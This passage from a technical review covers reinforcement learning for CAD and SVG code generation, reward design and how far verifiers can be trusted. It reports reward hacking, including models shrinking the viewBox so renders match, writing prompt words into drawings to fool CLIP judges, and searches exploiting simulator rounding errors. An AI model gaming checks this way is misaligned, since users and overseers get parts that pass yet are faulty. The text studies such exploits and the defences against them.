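Kabisov and colleagues reward single operations instead of whole programs. CADENA adds one operation at a time, based on the target and the part so far. During training, it adds up to ten operations for each target and tries 32 alternatives for each. The reward for an alternative is the IoU after that operation, or 0 if the program fails. The training software discards a group of 32 alternatives if none of them improves the part or if their rewards are almost identical. From each remaining group, CADENA learns from the two operations with the largest advantages, positive or negative.

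This should help with placing the plate's holes. When the box is finished but undrilled, the group contains only alternatives for the next operation, so a correctly placed hole is compared directly with a misplaced one. Kabisov and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation, which scales up the small difference in IoU between the two.

They then changed the reward and kept the rest of the training the same. One alternative measures the share of points on each surface that lie close to the other surface. It averages the results for two limits, which would be 0.2 and 0.4 mm on the 80 mm plate. A second version of this reward gives precision nine times the weight of recall, so extra material costs far more than missing material. On 1,000 MCB parts, the results were:

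| Reward | Mean IoU | Invalid parts |
|---|---|---|
| None, supervised training only | 0.847 | 11.7% |
| IoU | 0.914 | 0.9% |
| Surface match, equal weights | 0.900 | 0.7% |
| Surface match, mostly precision | 0.924 | 0.1% |
| IoU with a penalty for drifting | 0.934 | 0.0% |

Any of these rewards is much better than none, but the differences between them may not be real. Kabisov and colleagues compared IoU with and without the drift penalty again on the full MCB test set, and both scored 0.882. They did not repeat the comparison for the surface-match rewards. The weighting towards precision would also reduce the penalty for missing holes. The plate without holes would score about 0.98 with that weighting, compared with 0.97 with equal weights.

 

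Kabisov and colleagues also tried their own Generalized Match Score as a reward, starting from an earlier version of the model. On the MCB parts, the score rose from 0.686 to 0.729, but the mean IoU fell from 0.803 to 0.759 and the median Chamfer distance doubled. With IoU as the reward, the same starting model improved on all three measures. This is probably because the score tolerates position errors of up to 5%, so using it as a reward does nothing to reduce errors smaller than that. Kabisov and colleagues now use the score only to evaluate finished models.

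### Part families left out of training

Customers will ask for parts unlike any in the training data. To see how well training carries over, Zhang and colleagues removed ten of *BenchCAD*'s 106 families of parts and trained a copy of their small model on the rest. They trained a second copy on all 106. Both copies had supervised training first, then reinforcement learning with 16 programs per request. The table gives the results on the ten families:

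| Training | IoU | Programs that ran | Operation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, without the ten families | 0.397 | 89.8% | 0.305 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 0.464 | 100% | 0.339 |
| Supervised, with the ten families | 0.635 | 96.6% | 0.983 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 0.761 | 99.6% | 0.989 |

After reinforcement learning, the first copy wrote programs that always ran, even for unfamiliar parts, but the shapes of those parts improved only a little. Its IoU rose much more on the families it had trained on, from 0.577 to 0.757. Supervised examples of the ten families helped more than reinforcement learning without them. The paper counts the second copy's scores as generalization to unseen designs, but that copy had trained on other parts from the same families.

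Operation recall hardly changed, although the training directly rewarded it. A reward can make an operation more common only if the model already uses it at least occasionally, and a model that has never seen a twisted extrusion may not try one in 16 attempts. Across the whole benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the second copy's recall only from 0.871 to 0.892, so it had learned most of the operations from the supervised examples.

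Before reinforcement learning, about one in ten programs for unfamiliar parts crashed, which alerted anyone checking the parts to an error. Afterwards none crashed, and all the wrong shapes came from programs that ran, so checkers could no longer find any of the errors by looking for crashes.

### Machines rewarded by simulated physics

A reference shape is no use as a reward when many different designs would work. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, instead reward what a machine does. BesiegeField, built on the game *Besiege*, offers 27 kinds of block, such as wheels, hinges, springs and weights, and the model specifies where each one attaches. The reward for the simulated machine is

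```
R = valid × P
```

where "valid" is 1 or 0 and P measures performance. In the Movement task, a machine is valid if the game can build it without blocks running into each other, and P is the distance it travels.

The Throwing task, in which the machine has to throw a boulder, needs more safeguards because a vehicle or a ramp could move the boulder a long way without throwing it. Zhang and colleagues therefore surround the building area with a wall and count a machine as valid only if the boulder rises above 3 m. P is the boulder's greatest height multiplied by its greatest distance, so a throw straight up scores low.

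They trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, first on 9,982 machines designed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and then with GRPO. In one version of the training, the best machine in each group provides most of the learning signal. This suits design work, where an engineer can simulate many candidates and keep one. Each row of the table covers 50 machines per task:

| Training | Throwing: valid | Mean | Best | Movement: valid | Mean | Best |
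|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0.06 | 2.41 | 46 | 4.97 | 19.10 |
| Examples only | 9 | 0.11 | 5.54 | 40 | 4.67 | 20.23 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 12 | 0.13 | 5.92 | 41 | 3.72 | 24.08 |
| Both | 11 | 0.14 | 7.14 | 42 | 5.05 | 45.72 |

The best machine improved a great deal, but the typical machine didn't. In the last row, the mean Throwing score of 0.14 is almost equal to the best score, 7.14, divided by 50, so one machine earned nearly all the points. Without their best machines, the fully trained model would average about 4.2 on Movement and the untrained model 4.7.

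A maximum score set by one machine could be luck, but a model trained only on Throwing reached 43.70 on Movement, close to the 45.72 of the model trained for that task. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned something general about building machines. Two such scores are less likely to be luck than one, though a repeat with several hundred machines per model would be better evidence.

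Training also made the designs more alike. Zhang and colleagues compared catapults from a run that skipped the Gemini examples. Early in training, turning one catapult's construction plan into another's took about 11 changes on average. By the end it took 2.4, compared with 15.7 for catapults built by human players. The model mostly adjusted the positions and supports of a mechanism it already used, and rarely found a new one.

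## How optimization produces parts that pass and are wrong

Every automatic check passes some bad parts. This matters little when a designer makes a single part without trying to score well on the check, because a bad part would then pass only by accident. It matters much more when a search keeps the best-scoring of many candidates, or when training makes high-scoring programs more common. Both processes favor whatever scores high, including designs that exploit flaws in the check, and the result is reward hacking.

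### Why selection finds rare errors

Suppose one program in a thousand contains a trick that scores higher than any honest plate. Someone who generates a single plate will almost certainly not get it. Someone who generates n plates and keeps the one with the highest score gets it with probability

```
1 − 0.999ⁿ
```

This is 0.8% for 8 plates, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000.

Training can select even more strongly for a high score. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that writes drawings as code and is rewarded when the rendered drawing resembles its caption. The paper estimates that an early version of the model would need about a million attempts per drawing to match the score reached after fewer than 1,000 training steps. This estimate is rough because it comes from extending a fitted line.

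A check that agrees well with people on ordinary work can therefore fail on optimized work. In *RULER*, Ran, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had people rate 900 drawings that had not been optimized for an automatic aesthetic score, and found that the score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with their ratings. They then trained a model to increase a weighted sum of that score and two similar ones. On icons, the aesthetic score rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but a separate judge's score for overall quality fell from 0.395 to 0.262. The model had filled its icons with overlapping strokes and repeated decoration, and the average program had grown from about 300 tokens to 6,300.

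A model can exploit at least five things, each of which could let a bad version of the example plate pass. The middle column lists possibilities, and the last column gives the closest observed case.

| What the model exploits | How a bad plate could pass | Closest observed case |
|---|---|---|
| Render settings | A speck far from the plate makes the camera zoom out until the missing holes don't show | Vector graphics, 2025 |
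| The judge | Words engraved on the plate describe holes that aren't there | Vector graphics, 2025 and 2026 |
| The metric | The plate has no holes, because misplaced holes would score lower | Vector graphics, 2025 |
| The simulator | A coarse mesh averages away the peak stress at a sharp corner | Solar panels, 2026 |
| The gap between the specification and the need | The holes are exactly 5 mm wide, so M5 bolts bind | Solar panels, 2026 |

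The speck would work only if the camera zooms out to fit everything in the file. If the speck is 8 m away and the image is 768 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 10 mm, twice the width of a hole. Counting the solids in the file would reveal the speck.

### Two early examples

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. They had no formula for grasping, so people chose the better video from pairs of short clips, and software learned a reward from their choices. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that viewpoint. The researchers then added lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

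Exploits of simulated physics date back to at least the early 1990s, when the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures by keeping and varying the ones that moved best. Some swimmers twitched small body parts to gain speed from accumulated calculation errors. Some jumpers knocked two corners of their bodies together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims fixed the faults, creatures evolved movements that obeyed the laws of physics.

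Similar tricks have since appeared in systems that write code. Models have made images too small to show any detail, and a search has found surfaces so close together that a simulator let light through them. Language models have also written the right answer on the picture, a trick that the hand and the creatures couldn't use.

### Three exploits in rendered vector graphics

Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG) files describe a drawing as text, with commands for circles, rectangles and paths, much like a CAD script in two dimensions. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to rewrite pictures as SVG code. A model wrote 64 programs for each picture, and each program's reward depended on how closely its render matched the original and how short its code was. In a second task, a model drew from a written description.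 The paper describes three ways the models raised their reward without drawing better.

In one case, a model that redrew pictures as SVG files passed its test by shrinking the image. An SVG file contains a setting called the viewBox, which gives the size of the drawing's coordinate area, and the scoring script originally used it to choose the resolution of the render. The model learned to set the viewBox to one unit by one unit. The script then produced a tiny render and reduced the original picture to the same size, which removed almost all the detail from both, so they matched. This was possible because the model's output controlled the conditions of its own test. Rodriguez and colleagues now render every drawing at the size and proportions of the original picture.

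In the drawing task, the model used SVG's text command to print its prompt inside the picture. Part of the reward came from CLIP's rating of how well the picture matched the description. CLIP responds to written words as well as objects, so a picture of the words "purple clipboard" can score well without showing a clipboard. In the repaired version, the script deletes text commands before rendering, and a vision-language model supplies part of the reward.

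The remaining exploit ended in a collapse of training. To encourage compact code, the researchers used the reward

```
length reward = 1 − ( max(0, L − R/2) / R )²
```

where L is the length of the model's code and R is the length of the reference code. If the reference has 1,000 tokens, a program of 1,000 tokens earns 0.75 and a program of 500 earns 1. A program of 50 tokens also earns 1. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the reward keeps rising below half the reference length, while by their formula it stays level. Either way, this part of the reward does nothing to discourage a program that is far too short. The programs shrank until the model's output became unusable.

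The researchers tried giving a reward of −1 to any program below half the reference length. They found it more stable to give the length reward a weight of only 0.1 early in training and increase it once the model could draw well.

Rodriguez and colleagues don't report how often each exploit occurred or how much each repair helped, but their final training did improve the drawings. On 500 difficult pictures, their larger model's pixel error fell from 8.60 to 4.01. On average, its programs went from about 2,800 tokens longer than the reference programs to about 250 tokens longer.

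When a reward ignores code length, a model can add redundant shapes that lengthen the code without improving the picture. *RefineSVG* (2026) reports that its model tends to do this during training, so its reward includes a term for efficient code. *GVR-Coder* (2026), a system for drawing diagrams, guards against the opposite problem, diagrams that are too simple. Its judge deducts points for faults such as overlapping elements, so a model could lose fewer points by drawing very little. The paper describes this as a possible effect, not an observed one. To discourage it, the system gives a diagram full marks for complexity if it has at least 80% as many elements as the reference. A model could still meet that target by adding useless shapes.

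### Words and decoration that raise a judge's score

Penalizing text in a drawing isn't always enough to stop it. In Ran and colleagues' main method, a language model writes six criteria for each request, and a judge scores the drawing on each one. The researchers also tried a stricter set, with five criteria about structure and a sixth that penalized textual hints. The drawings still contained words from the prompt, and a separate judge gave them 0.536 for overall quality, compared with 0.693 for the main method. The penalty probably failed because the six scores were combined in a weighted average, so adding a label could raise a drawing's score on the other five criteria by more than the penalty lowered it.

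*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* instead gives no reward to a program that contains a text command. This removes the easy version of the trick, but a model could still draw letters from lines. CadQuery also has a text command, which can engrave words on a face, and a comment in the program could mislead a judge that reads the code as well as the renders. These CAD versions are possibilities, not reported cases. Whether a model that learns such a trick also cheats on other tasks is a separate question.

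A judge can also push a model towards a style that nobody asked for. In the same paper, a model rewarded by CLIP tended to use plain colours such as red and blue, while one rewarded by SigLIP, a newer model similar to CLIP, tended to use muted shades. Such a bias is harmless in a drawing, but it shows how closely a trained model follows the quirks of its judge.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found more damaging effects in a model that generates images directly, without code. When they trained it on a score that predicts human preference, the colours became more vivid and then unrealistic, and the measurements began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. When they used an object detector as the reward, the scenes became simpler, with the object in the centre. With every reward they tried, the images contained structural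 faults, such as distorted tennis rackets and duplicated limbs.

They then tested whether existing scores could detect such faults, using 202 pairs of images in which one had a visible fault and the other didn't. The human-preference score ranked the faultless image higher in 53% of pairs, close to chance. A common aesthetic score did so in only 42%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. Faults like these would matter much more in a machine part than in a picture.

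### The cube and other CAD cases

The simplest reward for a CAD program is 1 if it runs and builds a solid, and 0 if it doesn't. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConCAD* that this reward drives a model towards trivial shapes such as a cube. A program for a plate with four holes has more commands that can fail than a program for a cube. If the plate builds in 90% of attempts and the cube in 99.9%, the cube gets the higher average reward, even if the customer asked for the plate.

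However, Zhai and colleagues argued this point without measuring it. None of the reward combinations they compared used execution alone. They also warned that rewarding a program's text without running it produces dense scripts that don't execute, but they didn't test this either, because every combination included the execution reward.

Measured examples come from Tosca, a shape optimizer that uses no language model. In a stent study by Starostina and colleagues, Tosca lowered the stress on the surfaces it could move while strain built up elsewhere. When they used it on a flat plate, a coarse mesh made the design look better than it was.

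### Floating solar panels

The clearest example in three dimensions comes from a search that involved no training. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) asked a language model to write programs that arrange solar panels in a box on a flat roof. A simulator traced sunlight through each arrangement from sunrise to sunset and added up the energy collected. The model received the results and proposed changes to the best programs.

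The search soon found designs that seemed to collect about four times as much energy as a flat panel. In the best of these, candidate 104, panels hung in mid-air near the top of the box, and light could pass underneath them to reach other panels. The search needed only about a hundred candidates because a language model makes informed changes and doesn't have to find a trick by chance.

This was mainly a fault in the specification, although Brenner and colleagues describe it as a violation of physics. The simulator computed light, and the score didn't require panels to be supported. The fix was a script that checks connection by starting from the panels that touch the ground and moving to every panel that shares a corner with one it has already reached. The design gets a heavy penalty if any panel is left unreached. A panel balanced on a single corner would still pass, because the script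 doesn't test strength.

With that gap closed, the search found designs that scored well because of errors in the simulator. It produced slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels with tiny gaps between them. At that scale, rounding errors stopped the simulator from registering some panels as obstacles. Simulated light passed through them, so several panels could collect the same sunlight. Other designs had avoided shadows by extending outside the permitted box, and the scoring program now gives zero to any design that does this.

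A coding agent and a human expert found these faults by inspecting the winning designs. After the repairs, the best design beat a human-designed open cube with the same panel area by 2.9%. Both collect a little over twice as much energy as a flat panel. Most of the advantage of the fourfold designs was therefore probably false, although the earlier searches may have had different limits on panel area.

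*NeutronGym* (2026), a set of tasks in which AI agents design neutron instruments, also uses ray tracing. The paper argues that its reward can't hallucinate because a physical simulator computes it. That is an advantage over a language model's opinion, but the solar reward also came from a ray trace and still gave false scores. Neutron optics also has the advantage of a conservation law that limits the intensity an instrument can reach. A similar limit could help expose the solar slivers, since panels can't absorb more sunlight than enters the box. It might not expose the floating panels, because panels hanging in the air would still conserve energy.

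### Fixed conditions and unpredictable views

The most reliable defence against a render exploit is to stop the model from changing the render settings. *Video-Coder* (2026), a system that writes animated scenes for Blender, renders every scene in grey clay at one resolution and frame rate. This rule is meant for consistency, but it would also stop the viewBox trick. The model can still adjust the camera's framing, so it could leave a faulty object out of view. For CAD parts, the checking software should set the camera as well as the lighting, mesh density and units.

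Fixed cameras leave other places to hide a fault. The plate's holes can stop 1 mm short of the bottom without any change in the views from above. If a script chooses camera directions at random, about half of them lie below the plate. The chance that at least one of four views comes from below is

```
1 − (1/2)⁴ ≈ 94%
```

Keeping a fixed set of views secret protects less well than using random views, because a model can infer from the reward which faults lose points and adapt to the secret cameras over thousands of attempts. Random views can make the reward noisier, since one program may be scored from a harder view than another. A script can reduce this noise by using the same random views for all programs in a group. No outside view would reveal a sealed cavity. None of the projects in this section measured the benefit of random views.

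A similar precaution applies to metrics. *Back2Struct* (2026), a system that turns pictures of diagrams back into editable code, subtracts the score that a blank image would earn:

```
reward = (similarity − blank similarity) / (1 − blank similarity)
```

Negative values count as 0. A CAD version could use the part's bounding box as the baseline, and the plate without holes would then score 0 instead of 0.975.

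### Taking the lower of two scores

When a reward adds several scores together, a large gain on one can offset a loss on another. For example, in Ran and colleagues' experiment with the aesthetic score, that score rose from 4.3 to 6.7 on illustrations while the CLIP score fell from 0.244 to 0.196, although both were part of the reward. Hong and colleagues combined human preference with object detection and found that this only partly prevented reward hacking.

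Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReCAD*, use a stricter rule for CAD programs:

```
shape reward = min( IoU, scaled image similarity )
```

Li and colleagues compute the IoU under the best alignment. The other score compares renders of the two parts, and any similarity up to 0.55 counts as zero. Suppose a plate without holes has an IoU of 0.975 and an image similarity of 0.95, which becomes 0.89 after scaling. The reward is then 0.89, the lower of the two scores, and the model can't improve it by raising the IoU.

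Taking the minimum of the two scores protects against a trick that inflates only one of them. Holes that stop short of the bottom would still score well on both, since the IoU is 0.996 and a picture from above looks almost unchanged. Li and colleagues report better geometry than earlier systems, but their experiments don't compare the minimum with a sum or an average, so it's unclear how much this rule contributed.

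As published, the shape reward has a weight of 0.1 and the reward for the correct answer format has a weight of 0.9, so a correctly formatted reply with a useless part would receive at least 0.9. The two weights may be swapped in the paper. If they aren't, the format reward cancels out once every reply in a group has the right format, and only the shape reward then affects training.

### Rewards for the structure of the code

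Zhai and colleagues add a reward based on the program's text. Pattern-matching rules compare the generated program with the reference program and count how many of its design relations are present, such as mirrored features, repeated patterns and proportions. This works even if the program crashes. The total reward is

```
R = 0.1 × execution + 0.3 × code relations + 1.0 × IoU
```

As a check on the finished solids, the researchers measure how many geometric relations of the reference part are present, such as holes that share an axis or faces that are parallel. They call this the geometric constraint satisfaction rate (G-CSR). The table gives their results on DeepCAD:

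| Rewards used in training | IoU | Chamfer distance | G-CSR | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, supervised training only | 0.717 | 0.011 | 0.903 | 1% |
| Execution and IoU | 0.700 | 0.013 | 0.897 | 1% |
| Execution and code relations | 0.654 | 0.010 | 0.908 | 1% |
| Execution, G-CSR and IoU | 0.702 | 0.009 | 0.910 | 2% |
| Execution, code relations and IoU | 0.734 | 0.009 | 0.913 | 0% |

The model rewarded for execution and IoU scored an IoU of 0.700, and adding the code reward raised this to 0.734. The lower score isn't evidence of reward hacking, because hacking would have inflated the model's IoU, which instead got worse. Zhai and colleagues attribute the drop to sparse feedback from the geometry. The code reward probably helped by giving the model something to learn from when programs crashed.

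The third row is closer to a measured case of the model exploiting its reward. Without IoU in the reward, the model preserved the relations slightly better than before training, but its shapes overlapped the references much less. Even this case isn't clear, because the Chamfer distance in the same row is better.

The code reward's rules check the program's text without running it, so a program could earn reward for having the right commands in a section that has no effect on the finished part. The IoU term limits the benefit of this trick but doesn't remove it. The rules can also penalize a correct part whose program uses a different method from the reference.

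### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

The β × KL penalty in GRPO makes it costly for a model to move away from its starting point. In theory, if training runs to its optimum, a program that earns Δ more reward than the alternatives becomes more common by a known factor:

```
new odds = old odds × exp(Δ / β)
```

A trick might initially appear in one program in a thousand and produce parts that score 0.1 higher than parts made without it. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, about 0.3% of programs would end up using the trick. With β = 0.01, 96% would, and with no penalty, all of them would.

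The penalty limits improvements as well as tricks. Drilling the plate's holes correctly raises the IoU by only 0.025. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of a drilled plate by 1.3, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the trick also prevents training from making drilled plates much more common.

The experimental evidence is mixed. On three samples of 1,000 parts, Kabisov and colleagues got a better mean IoU and fewer invalid programs with the penalty, but a worse median Chamfer distance on all three. The IoU advantage disappeared on the full set of mechanical components.

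Rodriguez and colleagues turned off the penalty after finding that the reward rose further without it. A higher reward is weak evidence of better drawings when the reward has loopholes. Ran and colleagues also trained without the penalty. Two of the best-documented cases of reward hacking in vector graphics therefore come from models trained with no penalty to limit drift, but neither project tested whether one would have prevented the exploits.

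### A final check that training never uses

A model can't adapt directly to a check that has no influence on its training. Zhai and colleagues left G-CSR out of the reward for this reason, and it rose from 0.903 to 0.913. That is mildly reassuring, but G-CSR covers only the parts that build, so an untrained model whose programs failed 98% of the time still scored 0.850. G-CSR also tests relations similar to those in the code reward, so both could miss the same faults.

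*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) describes a more independent setup. During training, three vision-language models answered 4 to 12 questions about each animation and decided by majority vote. A different model judged the final tests, and people reviewed a sample of its verdicts. The reviewers agreed with 88.2% of verdicts before reinforcement learning and 88.7% afterwards. If the model had learned to fool judges in general, agreement should have fallen. However, the overall rate could stay similar even if the kind of error changed, for example if the judge passed more bad animations but rejected fewer good ones.

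People can also serve as the final check. Ran and colleagues showed people pairs of drawings without revealing which model had made each one. Excluding ties, they preferred the main method to the untrained model in 89.7% of pairs. This is stronger evidence than the rise in the automatic score, because people's choices were not used in training.

A final check becomes less independent each time someone uses it to choose between versions of a model. If a team trains 50 versions and releases the one with the best final score, it has also selected for a model that benefits from errors in that check. Choosing among 50 versions creates far less selection pressure than a million training programs do, but a team can avoid even that by using one set of parts to choose the model and another for the last test.

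### Tests on real parts

A simulator's rounding errors can't help a printed plate pass a physical test. Loading the plate produces real stress, including at corners where a coarse mesh would understate it. An unsupported panel falls, and a bolt can't go through a hole that exists only as a label.

The cost of physical tests adds some protection because it allows far fewer attempts. A trick that appears in one design in a thousand has about a 7% chance of turning up in the 75 prints in Du and colleagues' study, but it would almost certainly turn up among the 1.2 million programs in CAD-Coder's training. An automated laboratory reduces this protection as its tests become faster and cheaper.

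Even physical tests don't measure everything the user needs. If the tester always pushes the plate in one direction, a search will put material where it resists that force and remove it elsewhere, so the plate could break when someone knocks it from the side. If the test lasts an hour, nothing in the search prevents slow sagging over months. An oval hole can measure exactly 5 mm if the tester uses the caliper in only one direction.

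The wall and minimum height that Zhang and colleagues added to their simulated throwing task address the same kind of gap, and a test of a real catapult would need them too. The robot hand's trick could also work in a real laboratory, because it depended on the camera's position, not on a fault in the simulated physics. Testers can make such tricks harder by varying the direction and duration of the load, measuring from several sides, and choosing some tests only after the design is final.

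## Measuring how far a verifier can be trusted

A verifier can pass a bad part (a false accept) or fail a good one (a false reject). Measuring how often each happens requires running the verifier on parts whose faults are already known. The easiest way to get such parts is to damage correct ones on purpose. Software engineers have used this method, called mutation analysis, to check their tests since the 1970s, and Mallis and colleagues applied it to CAD.

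### Planting known faults

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect good parts that different people built in different ways.
2. Copy each part and plant one fault in each copy, in several sizes, such as holes that are 0.1 mm and 0.5 mm too narrow.
3. Confirm that each damaged part still builds and really violates the request.
4. Stop changing the checks, run every check on every part, and record each verdict separately.
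5. Count the false accepts for each type of fault, and the false rejects among the good parts.
6. After repairing a check, test it again on new faults.

The third step matters because some damage leaves the part correct. The example plate is symmetrical, so its mirror image is the same plate and a check should accept it. Adding a small hole near one corner wouldn't make the mirror image a different part, because turning it over would give the original. The mirrored part in the table below is therefore based on a variant of the plate with an off-centre 3 mm locating hole and countersinks on the top face.

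One of the checks in the table comes from *CAD-WAM* (2026), a text-to-CAD system, which tests whether a part has the same Euler characteristic as its reference. For a mesh with V vertices, E edges and F triangles, this is

```
V − E + F = 2 × (number of closed surfaces) − 2 × (number of through holes)
```

The correct plate has one closed surface and four through holes, so its Euler characteristic is −6. A missing hole changes this to −4. So does a sealed void in an otherwise correct plate, because the void's wall is a second closed surface.

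The verdicts in the table are illustrative. They follow from how each check works, and nobody has run this experiment.

| Plate | Validity and bounding box | Volume within 1% | List of holes | Euler characteristic | IoU of at least 0.95 | Renders from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad: one hole missing | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Bad: holes 4.5 mm wide | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
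| Bad: one hole too near the edge, leaving a 0.5 mm wall | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Bad: sealed void of 10 × 10 × 1 mm | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Bad: mirrored variant | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Good: each hole stored as two half-cylinders | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
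| Good: plate standing on its long edge | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| False accepts | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| False rejects | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The list of holes gives each hole's diameter, length and distance from the nearest edges, so it doesn't show whether a hole is on the left or the right. The last column assumes a viewer who notices everything visible, unlike the real judges described earlier.

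Requiring a part to pass all six checks would rule out these five faults, but it would also reject both good plates. Those false rejections are easy to fix in this case, because the script can merge half-cylinders and turn each plate to a standard orientation before measuring it. Testing one plate per fault shows which faults a check can miss, but estimating how often it misses them requires many parts and many sizes of fault.

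### Three tests of real checkers

*GOPR-CAD* (2026) describes a system in which a language model chooses from a fixed set of CAD operations, and reports that the system's six checkers caught all 86 planted faults. But the faults were drastic. The researchers tested the mounting-hole checker on a plate with no holes and the central-bore checker on a solid cylinder. A checker that accepts three holes where the request needs four could still catch every fault in such a test. The researchers also tested the mounting-hole checker on only five damaged parts, and by the formula given earlier for repeated prints, catching all five is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. None of the six checkers applies to 104 of the benchmark's 300 requests, so for those requests a part only has to be a valid solid to pass.

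Mallis and colleagues planted subtler faults, such as a cutout that doesn't go all the way through. Their finished tests caught 91% to 93% of the faults used to revise them but, as noted earlier, only 73% to 79% of new ones, so the higher figures overstate how well the tests work. Revision still helped, since the first drafts had caught 55% to 64% of the new faults. The true rate may be even lower than 73% to 79%, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the tests and the new faults, and a kind of fault that it tends to overlook could be missing from both.

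Their results also show how quickly false rejects add up. Among first-draft tests that ran, about 9% of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed the correct part, compared with 24% to 35% for GPT-4.1, depending on its instructions. A part has to pass about 15 tests, so if the errors were independent, a 9% error rate would reject roughly three quarters of all correct parts. Mallis and colleagues therefore discard any test that still fails the correct part after revision.

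*CAD-bench* is unusual in testing its scorer on good parts that someone built independently of the reference program. Its published table has five good parts and ten bad ones. All 15 build without errors, so checking only whether a part builds would accept all ten bad ones. The full score ranges from 0 to 1. With a pass mark of 0.5, two bad parts pass. One is a screw with no socket for the key, which scores 0.63, and the other is the flange with the slightly small bolt circle, which scores 0.80. A pass mark of 0.9 accepts all the good parts and rejects all the bad ones. The lowest-scoring good part is the benchmark's own reference gearbox, at 0.96, so it would fail at a pass mark of 0.97. The benchmark's designers chose the examples, and 15 are too few to give an error rate, but they are enough to show where a pass mark should go.

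### The share of accepted parts that are good

Suppose planted faults show that a verifier accepts 95% of good parts and 5% of bad ones. It doesn't follow that 95% of the parts it accepts are good. That share also depends on the base rate b, which is the fraction of candidates that were good to begin with. If the verifier accepts a fraction g of good parts and a fraction f of bad ones, then

```
share of accepted parts that are good = g·b / ( g·b + f·(1 − b) )
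```

For 1,000 candidates:

| Good candidates | Good parts accepted | Bad parts accepted | Share of accepted parts that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 20 (2%) | 19 | 49 | 28% |

The verifier is the same in both rows, and only the designer's success rate differs. A check that is equally good at judging brackets and gearboxes can therefore work well on brackets but be nearly useless on gearboxes, which models rarely get right.

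The finished tests by Mallis and colleagues miss about 21% of new faults when the request is detailed. If the tests accepted every good part, and models' real mistakes were as hard to catch as the planted ones, 54% of accepted parts would be good when 20% of all parts checked are good, and 9% when only 2% are. Real mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. The error counts should stay separated by type of fault, because a model that often gets diameters wrong but never leaves a void needs a different verifier from one that does the reverse.

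Many systems generate candidates until one passes. If the candidates are independent, this loop doesn't change the shares in the table. At a base rate of 20%, it stops after about four candidates on average, and the accepted part is good 83% of the time. At 2%, it takes about 15 candidates, and the accepted part is good 28% of the time. But the loop removes a useful warning. A single attempt at a hard request usually ends in rejection, so the user knows that something is wrong, whereas a loop nearly always gives the user a part that has passed.

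The worst case is a request that the model can't fulfil at all. Every candidate is bad, and the chance that at least one gets through in n attempts is

```
1 − 0.95ⁿ
```

If a verifier has an independent 5% chance of accepting each faulty part, the chance that it accepts at least one is 5% after one faulty attempt, 51% after 14 and 90% after 45. These chances would be higher if the model deliberately exploited the check.

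Users should therefore see how many attempts a part took. Suppose half of all requests have a base rate of 20% and half have 2%, and nobody knows which is which. A part that passes on the first attempt is good about 70% of the time, but one that passes on the fifteenth is good only about 38% of the time, because a long run of failures suggests that the request was hard.

### Combining checks that make different mistakes

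Requiring a second check can compensate for a low base rate. If both checks have the error rates above and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of bad parts pass both. At a base rate of 2%, the share of accepted parts that are good then rises from 28% to 88%. However, about 10% of good parts are now rejected, up from 5%.

The improvement shrinks quickly if the two checks tend to miss the same bad parts. For two checks that each pass a fraction f of bad parts, the fraction that passes both is

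```
f² + r·f·(1 − f)
```

where r is the correlation between their misses. In this table the base rate is 2%, and the false rejects are still independent.

| Correlation between misses | Bad parts that pass both | Share of accepted parts that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 41% |
| 1 | 5% | 27% |

When the misses coincide completely, the second check does slight harm, because it catches no more bad parts and rejects some extra good ones.

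On the example plate, five of the six checks accept the sealed void. Their agreement is weak evidence because none of the five detects a small change inside the plate. Combining volume and IoU adds especially little, since both change in proportion to the missing material. Combining the list of holes with the Euler characteristic works better. The plate with the void passes the hole check and the plate with narrow holes passes the Euler check, but only the mirrored plate, out of the five bad ones, passes both.

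*CADBench* (2026), a different project from *CAD-bench* and *BenchCAD*, checked how much its metrics overlapped on about a million generated programs. IoU and a score for surface coverage were only moderately correlated, and the paper concludes that they are related but not redundant. This is a good reason to report both, but it is weaker evidence for combining them as a verifier, because the correlation covers all the parts, including very bad ones that any metric would reject. Two metrics can rate poor parts differently and still both rate a plate with one missing hole highly. A direct test is to run both on the same planted faults and count how many pass both.

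Two language models trained on similar data are also less independent than they look, and a model that checks parts it designed is even less independent. If it misreads "8 mm from the nearest edges" as the distance to the rim of the hole when writing the program, it will probably make the same mistake when checking the result.

### Blind baselines

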